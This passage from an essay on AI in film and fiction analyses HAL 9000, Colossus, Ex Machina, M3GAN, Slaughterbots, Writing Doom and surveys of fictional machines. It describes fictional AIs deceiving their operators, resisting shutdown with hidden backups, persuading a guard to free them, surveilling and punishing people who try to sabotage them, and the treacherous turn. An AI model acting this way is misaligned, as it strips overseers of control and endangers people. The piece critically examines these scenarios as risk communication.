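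The sound then drops out, and the film cuts between the astronauts' lips and HAL's lens as HAL lip-reads. Movie Outline's *2001 A Space Odyssey* explains the scene as dramatic irony, since the audience shares the computer's point of view and knows something the astronauts don't. The *Los Angeles Review of Books*, in *Hal’s Ready for His Close-up*, likens the shot of the lens to a close-up of a character in crisis. The astronauts' precaution was reasonable but incomplete, because they had checked whether HAL could hear them but hadn't considered his sight. Wiener had seen the same gap in failsafe devices.

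When Poole goes out to replace the part, HAL kills him with a pod. Bowman hurries out in another pod to recover the body and forgets his helmet. HAL turns off life support for the three sleepers, and when Bowman orders him to open the doors, HAL answers, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." In the transcript at the University of Illinois, HAL then explains that he saw Bowman's and Poole's lips move. Bowman has to fire himself across open space into an emergency airlock that he can work by hand.

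Bowman then climbs into HAL's core and removes the modules one by one. HAL pleads with him, grows childlike and sings "Daisy Bell", a song that Clarke had heard a real computer perform. USC's *2001* notes that Bowman hardly speaks here, just as HAL was silent while the sleeping crew members died, so man and machine seem to have traded places. In a draft script held in the Stanley Kubrick Archive and partly reproduced in Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, a second HAL assures Bowman that he is doing the right thing. The finished film leaves out this reassurance, and it is easy to feel sorry for HAL even though it has just killed four people.

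### What did HAL want?

Earlier versions of the script gave the computer tamer reasons for refusing an order, each based on a rule. In one, the computer won't cut off the oxygen to two hibernating men because Asimov's First Law forbids it. In another, a computer called Athena keeps Bowman from chasing a lost antenna because Directive 15 forbids leaving the ship unattended. HAL's refusal in the finished film isn't based on any rule that the audience has heard, only on his own claim that the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardise.

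Kubrick explained HAL in interviews with the critic Joseph Gelmis in 1968 and 1969. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* quotes him as saying that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because he couldn't accept evidence that he was fallible. Far Out's *Stanley Kubrick once explained the purpose of HAL* quotes another passage, in which Kubrick says he wanted to convey a world of machines with at least our intelligence and "the same emotional potentialities". If so, HAL is dangerous because he is too much like a proud person.

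Clarke's novel, published the same year, gives a different explanation and had more room for one than the film. According to Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar*, the film originally had a narrator, but Kubrick gradually cut all the narration, and he counted only 40 minutes of dialogue in 160 minutes of film. Clarke's explanation appeared on film in *2010: The Year We Make Contact* (1984), a sequel written and directed by Peter Hyams. In it, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, switches HAL back on and discovers that the National Security Council had ordered HAL to hide the monolith from the crew. The order conflicted with HAL's basic programming and caused something like a paranoid breakdown.

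In Clarke's novels, the conflict is between two instructions:

- Report information accurately and conceal nothing.
- Conceal the monolith from the crew.

HAL can't be sure of obeying both his orders, to keep the mission secret and not to deceive the crew, while any crew member is awake and might ask about the mission. If the crew are dead, he can obey both perfectly because there is nobody left to deceive or keep the secret from. Neither order gives any weight to keeping the crew alive. This is another plot about literal obedience, but here the disaster results from a combination of two orders, each fairly sensible.

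The two explanations are compatible. The online edition of Dennett's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020) includes a line from Clarke's novel saying that HAL had begun to make mistakes but, "like a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms", would have denied it. The contradictory orders could have caused the first mistake, and his inability to admit it could have led to what followed. But different people are at fault in the two films. In *2001*, the astronauts treat a good record as proof that HAL can't be wrong this time. In *2010*, officials gave him a secret order without telling anyone who might have spotted the contradiction.

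The sequel also tests Chandra's diagnosis. To get away from Jupiter, the crew must use HAL's ship as a booster and leave him behind to be destroyed, and they fear that he will put the mission first again. Chandra tells HAL the truth, and HAL thanks him and carries out the plan. The scene is moving, and it suggests that the remedy is to stop ordering the machine to lie. It isn't much evidence about real machines, since the same people wrote both the diagnosis and the outcome. A film made sixteen years later by another director also can't settle what Kubrick meant.

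### Colossus

At the start of Joseph Sargent's *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the United States government gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer called Colossus, which the president calls "the perfect defense system". Colossus therefore doesn't have to trick anybody to get its power. It sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a radioactive moat so that no enemy can tamper with it, but its designer, Charles Forbin, can't get in either.

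In its first message, Colossus warns that there is another system and gives the coordinates. The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian, which the CIA had failed to recognize for what it was. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian. The president agrees, hoping to learn what the Soviet machine can do, and doesn't notice that Colossus has outmaneuvered him. The two computers start by exchanging sums such as 2 × 1 = 2, which amuses everyone. Soon they move on to mathematics that no one in the room can follow, and then to a code of their own. This may be the neatest way any of these films shows superior thinking, because the audience can follow the exchange only up to a point and concludes for itself that the machines have surpassed people.

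When the alarmed leaders cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The leaders quickly restore the link. Colossus intercepts one missile, but the other destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. From then on, people obey the computers out of fear.

Some invented figures show why the threats work so well. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that Colossus will carry out a threat, and that a missile would kill 200,000 people. Refusing an order would then lead to 100,000 deaths on average, more than obeying almost any single order would cause. When the computers demand the death of Guardian's designer and threaten Moscow, Soviet agents kill him. Each concession can look sensible by itself, but this one removes somebody who might have helped to stop the machines.

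Colossus puts Forbin under constant surveillance. He pretends that a colleague, Cleo Markham, is his mistress so that the computer will let them be alone in bed, where they can pass messages. The trick seems to work. The two governments begin secretly replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes, which they expect to take three years. Then Colossus orders them to aim the missiles at countries it doesn't yet control, giving the technicians an excuse to open them much sooner. Forbin's team celebrates. But Colossus has been watching the sabotage, and during a worldwide broadcast it detonates two of the missiles, killing thousands, so that people will learn "by experience" not to interfere.

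Colossus's makers wanted it to prevent war, and it pursues that goal. It offers humanity a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied dead". It shows little sign of hatred, although it has the programmers who tried to overload it shot and leaves their bodies lying for a day. Killing them serves the goal, as does every other cruelty in the film, because nobody can start a war if nobody can disobey Colossus. The goal is badly set because it includes only the prevention of war, and not what people lose when war is prevented this way.

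Forbin makes his decisive mistake before the story begins. He was so anxious to keep saboteurs out that he left his own side without access too, much as Sledge did in "With Folded Hands".

### *Ex Machina*

Ava, the robot in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), is locked in an apartment, but she can talk and cause power cuts. Her maker, Nathan, runs a search-engine company from an isolated house. He invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to spend a week giving her a version of the Turing test. In the usual version, a judge talks to a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is a person. Caleb can see that Ava is a machine, and Nathan wants to know whether Caleb will still come to believe that she has a mind.

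The film consists largely of their conversations. Ava says she would like to stand at a busy intersection and watch people. She seems to be falling in love with Caleb, and he begins to return the feeling. Power cuts turn off Nathan's cameras, and during one she warns Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb then learns that Nathan will wipe her memory after the test, and finds footage of earlier robots that Nathan held captive. He tells Ava he will get Nathan drunk and reprogram the doors to open during a power cut instead of locking.

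Nathan has heard all this on a battery-powered camera. He tells Caleb that Ava was only pretending, that he chose Caleb for his emotional profile, and that the real test was whether she could use him to escape. Nathan thinks he has caught them in time, but Caleb suspected that somebody was listening and has already altered the doors. When the power goes out, Ava walks out. She and another robot, Kyoko, kill Nathan. Ava then covers herself in artificial skin from older models and leaves in Caleb's helicopter, while Caleb, locked inside the house, begs her to let him out.

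So Ava outwits Caleb, who has already outwitted Nathan. She doesn't need to understand the locks, because Nathan has introduced her to Caleb, who understands them and sympathizes with her. Nathan's test has a flaw that he couldn't fix by being cleverer. He gives Ava the goal of escaping and counts it as a success if she persuades Caleb to free her, so the better she does, the closer she comes to getting out. He presumably wants her to try convincingly but stay put, and his only safeguard is his confidence that he will notice in time.

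It is hard to say whether Ava is malicious. Nathan is her jailer and plans to erase her, so she has reason to turn on him. Leaving Caleb behind looks crueller, but by then he is no use to her and knows what she is. That might be reason enough for a planner with no feelings about him, and a frightened human prisoner might do the same. On a second viewing, nearly everything she tells Caleb could be either sincere or a tactic, and he has no way to tell which.

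Garland has said the film grew out of years of discussions with a friend who knew neuroscience and believed that machines could never become sentient. By that account, he began with a question about minds. Viewers can still take the film as a warning about containment, but they may also sympathize with the imprisoned machine and reasonably want it to escape.

### *M3GAN* and its sequel

In *M3GAN* (2022), directed by Gerard Johnstone, a toy designer gives a robot doll an instruction that sounds as kind as Sledge's. The designer, Gemma, takes in her eight-year-old niece, Cady, after Cady's parents die in a car crash. Gemma doesn't know much about comforting a child, so she finishes the doll, M3GAN, which she has been developing without her employer's knowledge, and tells it to protect Cady from physical and emotional harm.

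The doll works well at first and soon takes over much of the parenting. Then a neighbour's dog attacks Cady, and M3GAN kills it. When a boy bullies Cady, M3GAN tears off his ear and chases him into the path of a car. M3GAN then kills the neighbour, who has been harassing the family about the missing dog. M3GAN interprets "harm" a little more broadly each time. When Gemma looks for the video logs, she finds them corrupted or deleted.

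Gemma switches the doll off and takes it to the laboratory for repair, but it turns itself back on. It can't protect Cady while it is off, so it now treats even its makers as threats. It kills Gemma's boss and his assistant and arranges the bodies to look like a murder-suicide. It then goes home to remove Gemma, its last rival for Cady's care. Cady stops it by driving a screwdriver into a chip in its head. In the final shot, a camera in the smart home turns to follow Gemma and Cady, which suggests that M3GAN had also prepared for being stopped.

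For most of the film, a badly set goal explains the killings. Gemma's order sets no limit on the means, and the doll alone decides what counts as harm. Gemma also gives it access to its own logs and power switch. But the script makes the lesson less clear. M3GAN short-circuits after the dog's attack and then behaves more independently, so a viewer could blame a damaged part. Towards the end she is plainly jealous and enjoys herself. James Wan, who produced the film and devised its story with the screenwriter, Akela Cooper, has said that the concept is about "relying too much" on technology. This fits Gemma, who builds a machine to avoid a difficult conversation with a grieving child.

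The sequel, *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), turns the killer into a protector. M3GAN has survived as a backup in the smart home and offers to help Gemma fight AMELIA, a military robot built from M3GAN's stolen design, which seems to have escaped from the army. Late in the film, we learn that Christian, who campaigns with Gemma for AI regulation, has been steering AMELIA to frighten governments into getting rid of AI. The danger is human misuse of AI until AMELIA reboots with a mind of her own and decides to exterminate humanity.

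M3GAN says she is sorry, helps because it is right, and finally destroys herself to stop AMELIA. Her sacrifice is less convincing as proof of good character because she turns out to have kept another backup. Gemma later tells Congress that people should cooperate with AI instead of trying to control it. She may be right about M3GAN, but she has no better way of checking than Caleb had with Ava. The producer Jason Blum later said the makers had thought they could do anything with the character, including turning her "from a bad guy into a good guy", and had overestimated how attached people were to her.

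### The price of drama

The machine in a film needs a personality. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI*, Beth Singler, who studies AI and religion at the University of Zurich, says that an AI in a story has to be able to communicate with the other characters. She thinks this reinforces our habit of taking communication as a sign of intelligence. In *2001*, Bowman says that HAL acts as if he has emotions because his programmers wanted him to be easier to talk to, and that nobody can truthfully say whether he has any. The rest of the film makes it hard to stay that neutral. Viewers who learn from HAL to listen for a menacing voice may overlook a system that outmanoeuvres people without speaking.

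The audience must also be able to follow the machine's motive, and human motives are the easiest to follow. HAL's contradictory orders take a while to explain, which may be why he seemed merely proud or mad until the sequel. M3GAN begins with an instruction and ends up jealous. The audience has to be able to follow the maker too. The novelist L. R. Lam, also speaking to TechRadar, complains that fiction often gives an AI a single inventor, although science is far more collaborative. Forbin has a team, but Nathan works alone in his house with nobody to overrule him, so Ex Machina can't show who would have to say no in a company with thousands of staff.

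A late reveal also has the drawback that someone must explain to the audience that the machine planned ahead. HAL tells Bowman about the lip-reading, Colossus announces that it saw the sabotage, and Nathan explains Ava's tactics to Caleb. A real system that had deceived its operators would usually have no reason to tell them. But if nobody in a film explained the plan, its success would look like a run of bad luck, and most viewers would feel cheated. Such neat explanations can also invite good-story bias, the tendency to judge a scenario likely because it makes a good story.

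The hero can win only if the machine has a weakness. Poole says HAL controls every aspect of the ship's operations, but the emergency airlock opens by hand. M3GAN has a vital chip that can be reached with a screwdriver. Colossus has no such flaw, and Forbin can only shout "Never!" when it tells him that he will come to love it, though Jones later wrote a sequel called *The Fall of Colossus*. The film of *Colossus* had a budget of $2 million and took about $309,000 in the American cinemas that *Variety* tracked, while *M3GAN* cost $12 million and made about $182 million worldwide. *Colossus* also had no big stars and opened with no publicity, so these figures don't show that audiences insist on a weakness.

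Some of these weaknesses are worth copying, though others, like the screwdriver, are just luck. Bowman survives because the ship has a door he can open without the computer, which is good engineering.

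## How do campaigners use short films?

Campaign groups usually give their films about AI away online, while the makers of *M3GAN* had to sell tickets. Online viewers can leave at any second, so campaign films last minutes instead of hours, which leaves room for one argument and very little plot. The film may have no hero, and if it has one, the hero doesn't have to win. Often someone appears at the end and asks viewers to do something, such as support a treaty.

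A free film may still attract few viewers. Suzy Shepherd, a British film-maker, has made two short films about AI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024), she says that most short films go unnoticed on YouTube, and recalls interesting ones that got about 12 views. She still thinks fiction has an advantage over a documentary because it can be "a bit more sneaky". People who would resist a lecture on AI may watch a story, and those who aren't interested in the subject will at least have enjoyed the film.

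Companies can use short films in the same way. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* presents "Sweetwater", the first film from a Google programme that commissions shorts about people and AI. In the film, directed by Michael Keaton, a dead celebrity's son comes across a holographic AI in his childhood home. Like a campaign, a company that sells AI has reasons to prefer some stories to others.

### *Slaughterbots*

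*Slaughterbots* (2017) lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds and starts like a product launch. The head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows a live audience a drone that fits in his palm. It has a camera, face recognition and a small explosive charge. After a few tricks, it flies at a dummy and blows open its skull. He tells the audience that $25 million now buys enough drones to kill half a city, "the bad half".

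In the news reports that follow, drones have killed senators from one party at the US Capitol, and nobody knows who sent them. Drones then hunt down politically active students at their universities. At the end, Stuart Russell, the computer scientist quoted earlier on fetching the coffee, appears as himself. He says that the component technologies already exist and that there is still time to prevent what viewers have just seen.

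A product launch suits a very short film because most viewers already know the format, and a salesman has a natural reason to explain what his weapon does. Russell told Crowder (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the idea came entirely from the production company and that little of his own one-page outline survived. The drones are all computer-generated, including the one in the salesman's hand.

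Russell wanted a film because he thought he was failing to explain the danger of autonomous weapons in words. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person directing them, so a few people can launch as many as they can buy. He compared this to the way Google serves a billion customers without a billion employees. But a very senior official at the US Defense Department had responded to a different risk, assuring him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet.

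The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, paid for the film *Slaughterbots*. It came out in November 2017, during United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots showed it at an event for delegates. Some early coverage credited the film to that campaign and left out the institute, so viewers could easily have been mistaken about who paid for it. By late December the film had more than two million views. A sequel in 2021, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, showed more attacks on civilians and repeated the call for a ban.

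### Would anybody build them?

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, criticized the film within weeks. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2017), he wrote that it "works great" as propaganda but fails miserably as an argument for a ban.

Scharre accepts that the technology exists. His quarrel is with what the film assumes about governments and terrorists. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article that argues for developing military AI, quotes his list of four assumptions, which in substance are:

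- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody has an effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He thinks these range from questionable to "completely fanciful". The United States was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or hack small drones, and he says chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubts that a ban would keep such weapons from terrorists, because anyone can turn a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon, much as terrorists already use cars to kill.

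Russell replied in January 2018 with three colleagues from the institute, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces long extracts from their reply. To challenge the first assumption, they cite the Switchblade, an anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan that was already in mass production and had a launcher for firing several. They also cite a 2016 test in which three American fighter jets released 103 small drones that flew as a swarm. These examples are decent evidence of a trend, but the Switchblade needed a radio link to its operator, and the swarm's drones were unarmed.

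On defences, they cite the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They say that after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, Britain's countermeasures were still at most 1.5% effective. The comparison shows that a desperate country can fail to invent a defence in time. It is a weak reply to the argument that chicken wire would stop the drones, though people can't spend their lives behind chicken wire. The drones have to come within an inch of a person's forehead, and the bombers did not have to get that close.

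They answer the last two assumptions with an argument about price. They expect mass-produced drones to cost less than AK-47 rifles and to remove the need to train, feed and house soldiers. They think the terrorist group ISIS, which had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, could probably have bought millions of these drones on a black market. A group that could never field thousands of soldiers could then launch attacks as large as a state's.

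The danger of such an attack depends heavily on the number of drones. Suppose a group sends 10,000 drones after 10,000 people. Half of them malfunction, which Russell told Crowder would still be good enough for a weapon of this kind, and nets and jamming stop nine-tenths of the rest. The attack kills 500 people. A group with 50 human pilots could attack only 50 people at a time, and the same defences would limit the deaths to two or three before everyone else could take shelter. Even a very effective defence may therefore not be enough if someone can get 10,000 drones. This makes Scharre's doubt that governments would mass-produce these weapons and then lose them a stronger argument than his recommendation of chicken wire as a defence.

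Russell also argues that a treaty would limit the number of weapons. He agrees that terrorists could make small numbers of autonomous drones, but says that a group with only a few dozen might as well pilot them. Chemical weapons are easy to make too, and he thinks the convention against them has worked because it keeps large amounts off the market. Russell and Scharre both expect some crude weapons to evade a ban, but they disagree about whether banning mass-produced ones would be worthwhile.

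Other critics doubted that anybody would bother using such drones. Peter Lee, who teaches politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, pointed out in *The Conversation* that 850,000 people were murdered in Rwanda in three months in 1994, mainly with machetes and garden tools. But drones would need hardly any of the many killers that massacre required. In the same article, Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University defended the film as a wake-up call more than a realistic forecast. Three years after its release, a sceptic in an online discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* remarked that nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, and took this as a sign that they weren't so easy or useful.

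The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both sides. Factories there and in Russia have made small explosive drones in huge numbers, which makes mass production seem much less fanciful, although people still pilot most of them. Soldiers also hang netting over roads to catch the drones, a defence similar to Scharre's chicken wire.

The drones in *Slaughterbots* work as designed, so the film warns of misuse and the arms race behind it, and has little to do with machines that outwit people. A treaty that limits who can get the weapons is at least the right sort of remedy. Scharre made a similar distinction in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), where he told listeners to picture the Terminator and then discard that image, because people design, build and launch these weapons.

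Shepherd says *Slaughterbots* made her much more afraid of autonomous weapons. She told the Future of Life Institute that she would still fear them more than engineered pandemics, even if she now read that pandemics were the bigger danger. This is some evidence of the film's power, but also a reason to be wary of it, since her fear no longer depended on how likely the danger was. In the film, a salesman boasts that his drones can't be stopped, and nobody on screen argues with him. When Crowder asked whether that was just salesmanship, Russell said that a salesman would of course say so, but that he didn't know of any effective countermeasures himself. Scharre later made the case against the boast.

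### *Writing Doom*

Nearly all of Shepherd's *Writing Doom* (2024) takes place around one table, and nobody dies. Writers on a television drama about British intelligence learn that the executives want next season's villain to be a superintelligence. Max, a new writer, got the job because fans liked his stories about the show, but he is also studying for a doctorate in machine learning. He and the head writer both think a superintelligence would make a bad villain, the head writer because it would be too easy to defeat and Max because it would be impossible to defeat.

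The set-up gives the characters a professional reason to object, because they need heroes who can win. Each time Max rules out one way of winning, they look for another. Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute that she gave the characters different ages and interests so that someone at the table would raise any objection a viewer might have. She rewatched *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven, to see how a film set in a single room could hold people's attention.

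She made *Writing Doom* for a contest, partly with her own money. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the contest's web page, called for creative work in any medium that explained superintelligence and its risks. Entry was free, and more than 180 submissions arrived between 31 May and 31 August 2024. The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000, but it liked *Writing Doom* enough to add a grand prize of $20,000. According to the institute's newsletter, *Illustrating Superintelligence* (2024), the general public was the main audience for all the entries.

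Entrants had to help their audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?", so anyone who thought that it posed no threat would have struggled to enter. The nine judges still rewarded varied work, including a set of magazine covers from the future, a graphic novel about a spaceship's AI and an interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In another winner, Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, a president announces a plan to wild applause, and the people who have to carry it out wonder what all the new data centres are for. One judge criticised a runner-up, a game about managing an AI company, because nearly all technological progress in it seemed to make society worse off.

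An unofficial transcript, *Writing Doom* (2026), gives most of the film's dialogue, though it often credits lines to the wrong character. Shortened, the main objections and the answers to them go like this:

| Objection | Answer in the film |
|---|---|
| Chatbots only predict the next word. | A superintelligence would be something else, far better than people at many kinds of thinking. |
| Nothing could be that much smarter than us. | There is no known limit. An AI that could improve its own code might get better at improving it each time. |
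| A machine can't want anything. | Genes don't make conscious decisions either, but they act on the world in ways that serve their "goals". |
| A goal like winning at chess is harmless. | The surest way to win might be to take all the world's computers and electricity and use them to learn more chess. |
| If it's so smart, it would know what we meant. | Our genes "meant" sex to produce babies. We know that, and we invented condoms. |
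| We could tell it to follow our values. | In training, people can only approve or disapprove of what it does, so they can't know whether good behaviour will last. |
| We could watch it and turn it off. | It could act helpful until it was too powerful for anyone to stop. |
| A machine can't be evil. | People who flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants that live there. |
| We could lock it underground with no internet. | Neanderthals couldn't hold Einstein for ever, and companies are connecting their AI systems to the internet anyway. |
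| We could turn off the power everywhere. | Nobody could persuade the whole world to do that at once, against an enemy it can't see. |
| Then how would it kill us? | Max doesn't know. He doesn't know how the chess program Stockfish will beat him either, only that it will. |

The most developed answer is about watching the AI. Max asks the others to imagine a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can try out the candidates, but they all know they're being watched, so a thief will behave well until he controls the company. The child may even prefer the thief, because an honest adult won't allow ice cream for dinner every night and the thief will say it's good for your teeth.

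The film was nearly made without this scene. Shepherd had one AI safety researcher check her first draft, then showed the script to a second adviser about a week before filming. He told her that the script was interesting but didn't worry him without the main point, which she had left out. Specialists call this point the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong.

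The second adviser was right, because several of the other answers depend on this one. A weak player can know he will lose to Stockfish without knowing how, but Stockfish starts each game with the same pieces as its opponent. If it had only a king and a few pawns, a competent amateur would beat it. A new AI on somebody else's computer might be in that position. The comparison works only if the AI can first gain resources without anybody noticing, as the thief in the child's company does. The head writer partly recognizes this when he complains that Max's side keeps relying on the same argument, that the AI is smarter.

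The answer about genes is right that knowing what somebody wanted from you doesn't make you want it too. But we can infer little from it about whether training will work, because engineers can retrain a model whose behaviour they dislike, while genes can't adjust us a week after we use condoms. The chess example also assumes an AI with a single goal. Thorstad's objection, that staying on might help with one goal and harm others, never comes up in quite that form.

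Max always knows more than the people who disagree with him. The interviewer asked Shepherd whether she had considered adding a sceptical machine-learning expert. She thought it might have made a good scene, but said plenty of people were already telling the public not to worry, and she had to choose what to say. She followed advice to give Max some doubts, and late in the film he admits that the arguments are "really fuzzy". One of his more confident lines, that people would lose control "by default", closely matches the contest's web page. Shepherd says she copied a line from that page and kept it even though her second adviser wasn't sure about it.

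One film-maker who won a prize for a film about AI risk was uneasy about making it. She said that a bad argument can make as good a film as a good argument, and often a better one. She could have made another film about how AI risk doesn't matter, so this one felt a bit like propaganda to her, even though she believed it. Her interviewer replied that the film had good arguments behind it. He was speaking for the organisation that had given her the prize, but his reply is fair, because viewers can check a film's arguments, even if they can't check the dread they felt watching *Slaughterbots*.

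*Writing Doom* also includes a complaint about other films. When a colleague protests that it isn't a fair fight, Max says stories have trained people to believe every fight can be won. One of the writers suggests giving the superintelligence an off switch and sending the heroes up a tower. The head writer says that isn't what the show is about and rings the producers, who tell him to drop the "super" and write about ordinary AI. Max then proposes setting the season in the present, with heroes who try to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence before people know what they're doing. His colleagues add a pause in the arms race, research and international cooperation. Although no character addresses the audience directly, the ending is close to the position of the film's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known open letter in 2023 calling for a pause.

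### A script for something smarter than the writer

Max never has to show how a superintelligence would talk its way out of confinement. He mentions Einstein and the Neanderthals, and the others imagine the rest. *Escape Experiment*, a French short shot in 2023 on about $3,000 of crowdfunding, attempts the harder task of showing the persuasion. An AI tries to get onto the internet in the middle of the night, and only her programmer and a janitor are there to stop her. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which one person plays an AI and tries, using only text, to persuade another to let it out.

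A superhuman persuader is hard to portray because a human has to write its lines. If the lines don't convince viewers, the janitor looks stupid for giving in. The director admitted that the plot needed some creative liberties, and expected some viewers to find it far-fetched and others to think it didn't go far enough. Shepherd's discussion avoids this problem, but her viewers have to take the AI's powers on trust.

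In her next film, *Seat at the Table* (2026), Shepherd put an AI on screen. A girl called Eva visits her father's AI company and meets Liam, the company's main system, whom she imagines as a polite and very clever child. Her father's co-founder says that the latest version, Liam 7, is too dangerous to release, and Eva begins to wonder whether her father can control what he has made. This reverses the roles in *Writing Doom*, where humanity was the child and the AI was the adult. Showing the AI as a child makes it easier to like and probably easier to underestimate, but it also gives the AI a human face, which is what misleads people in *Ex Machina*.

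Shepherd made *Seat at the Table* for people who know fairly little about AI. She asked viewers to show it to such people and tell her how they reacted. She had found similar reports about *Writing Doom* very helpful, because it is hard to tell what effect a film is having. A view count shows that people started the video, but not whether it convinced them or they already agreed with it.

Viewers' comments are also weak evidence that a film changes minds. Pluimers (2025) quoted some that he liked from the film's YouTube page in *Writing Doom*, a post on his personal blog. One commenter, who worked in machine learning, said the same arguments had already been driving them insane, so the film can hardly have converted them. Another wrote a new scene to answer the question that Max couldn't. In it, Max writes down one way to kill everybody and passes it to a colleague, who agrees that it would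 work and must never reveal it, so the audience still doesn't learn the plan. Pluimers recommended the film but still doubted that superintelligence would arrive in his lifetime. To find out whether a film changes minds, researchers would have to compare its viewers with similar people who hadn't seen it.

When she released *Seat at the Table*, Shepherd wrote that stories about AI, including her own, tend to be so gloomy that they discourage people from acting. *Slaughterbots* at least gave its viewers a treaty to support, while someone who has just watched Max rule out every way of winning may reasonably decide to think about something else. The early drafts of *Seat at the Table* were darker, and she was stuck on them until she remembered that she was first drawn to AI because it was interesting. She says that showing how good the future could be, the usual cure for gloom, does almost nothing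 for her. In her next project, she wants to make preventing the disaster look exciting.

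## Which risks do these stories show, and which do they leave out?

The last three sections cover famous stories, such as those about HAL and Skynet, which may not be typical of fiction about machines. Several groups of researchers have surveyed large numbers of works to see what the machines in them are like, and their findings depend a good deal on which works they chose.

### Counting fictional machines

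CFI's researchers surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will help them live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will fulfil their desires, but fear that they will then have no use for one another. They hope it will give them power over other people, but fear it will turn on them. In each pair, whether the hope or the fear comes true depends largely on who stays in control.

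Some of the older stories start with the hope and end with the fear. In *R.U.R.*, Domin promises to free people from labour but helps to bring about their extinction. In "The Machine Stops", Vashti has everything she wants and can't understand why her son wants her to visit him. Only the last of the four fears involves a machine rebelling, so writers have worried about other things too. But the list doesn't show how often each fear comes up, and we can't learn much about fiction alone from a sample that mixes novels with forecasts.

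Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, did count, and they counted only fiction. Seven members of a Japanese association of science-fiction writers, six of them critics, helped to pick 115 AIs from works dating from 1912 to 2019. Two experts scored each AI from 0 to 1 for qualities such as consciousness, language and resemblance to a human body. A statistical method that groups similar cases then sorted the AIs into four types, with these average scores:

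| Type | Number | Example | Human shape | Consciousness | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy, the hero of Osamu Tezuka's comics | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | The Robot Mother in Maurice Hugi's "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

The human type is the largest, at 40% of the AIs, and its most common job is housework. The buddies are mostly vehicles and equipment, but they score about as high for consciousness as the robots that look like people. Of the 115 AIs, 97 belong to types that average above 0.8 for consciousness.

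The friendliness scores are more surprising. No type averages below 0.56, and the one that includes Skynet averages 0.82. If the scale means what its name suggests, the typical fictional AI is fairly friendly towards people. This is partly because of how the experts chose the AIs. They looked for variety and kept only the original when several were alike, so imitations of the Terminator would not have added to the count. Only seven of the AIs first appeared in a film, so the sample represents what writers have imagined better than what audiences have watched.

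*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) covered far more works by relying on a language model's recall of them. The model listed works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, then turned each decision into a question and generated some alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions from 824 works, 95 of which are science books. The model did not consult the works themselves, so its descriptions of them could be wrong.

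The paper reports that AIs in science fiction make decisions people approve of only 21.2% of the time. This figure is based on 51 questions from six works and the judgement of three people. The works are *2001*, *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, Asimov's "Runaround" and Nick Bostrom's non-fiction book *Superintelligence*, which includes a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. A sample that includes Skynet and the paperclip machine was bound to score low, and the result can't be generalised to the other 818 works.

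A second, broader analysis covers 13,058 moments from 783 works, and the model also supplied a reason for each bad decision. Misread instructions were the most common reason, at 14.8%. Utilitarian calculation, which here means harming some people for a greater good, accounted for 14.6%, and conflicting goals for 11.9%. Self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%, and hatred isn't among the ten most common reasons. By this count, plots in which a machine follows instructions too literally are much more common than plots in which it revolts.

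That may be partly a fault in the model's memory. In one mistake that Sermanet and colleagues describe in detail, the model recalled that Skynet launched its missiles because it reasoned that this would preserve the planet, but in the film Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. If the model often replaced self-preservation with cold calculation in this way, the 5.1% is too low.

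The way the model built its list matters even more, because it included only works in which a machine makes a moral choice. The computers in "Computers Don't Argue" don't choose anything, and the harm comes from people who can't or won't correct a record. A story about companies racing each other might not include any bad decisions by a machine. This method would tend to miss structural risk, however many works the model recalled.

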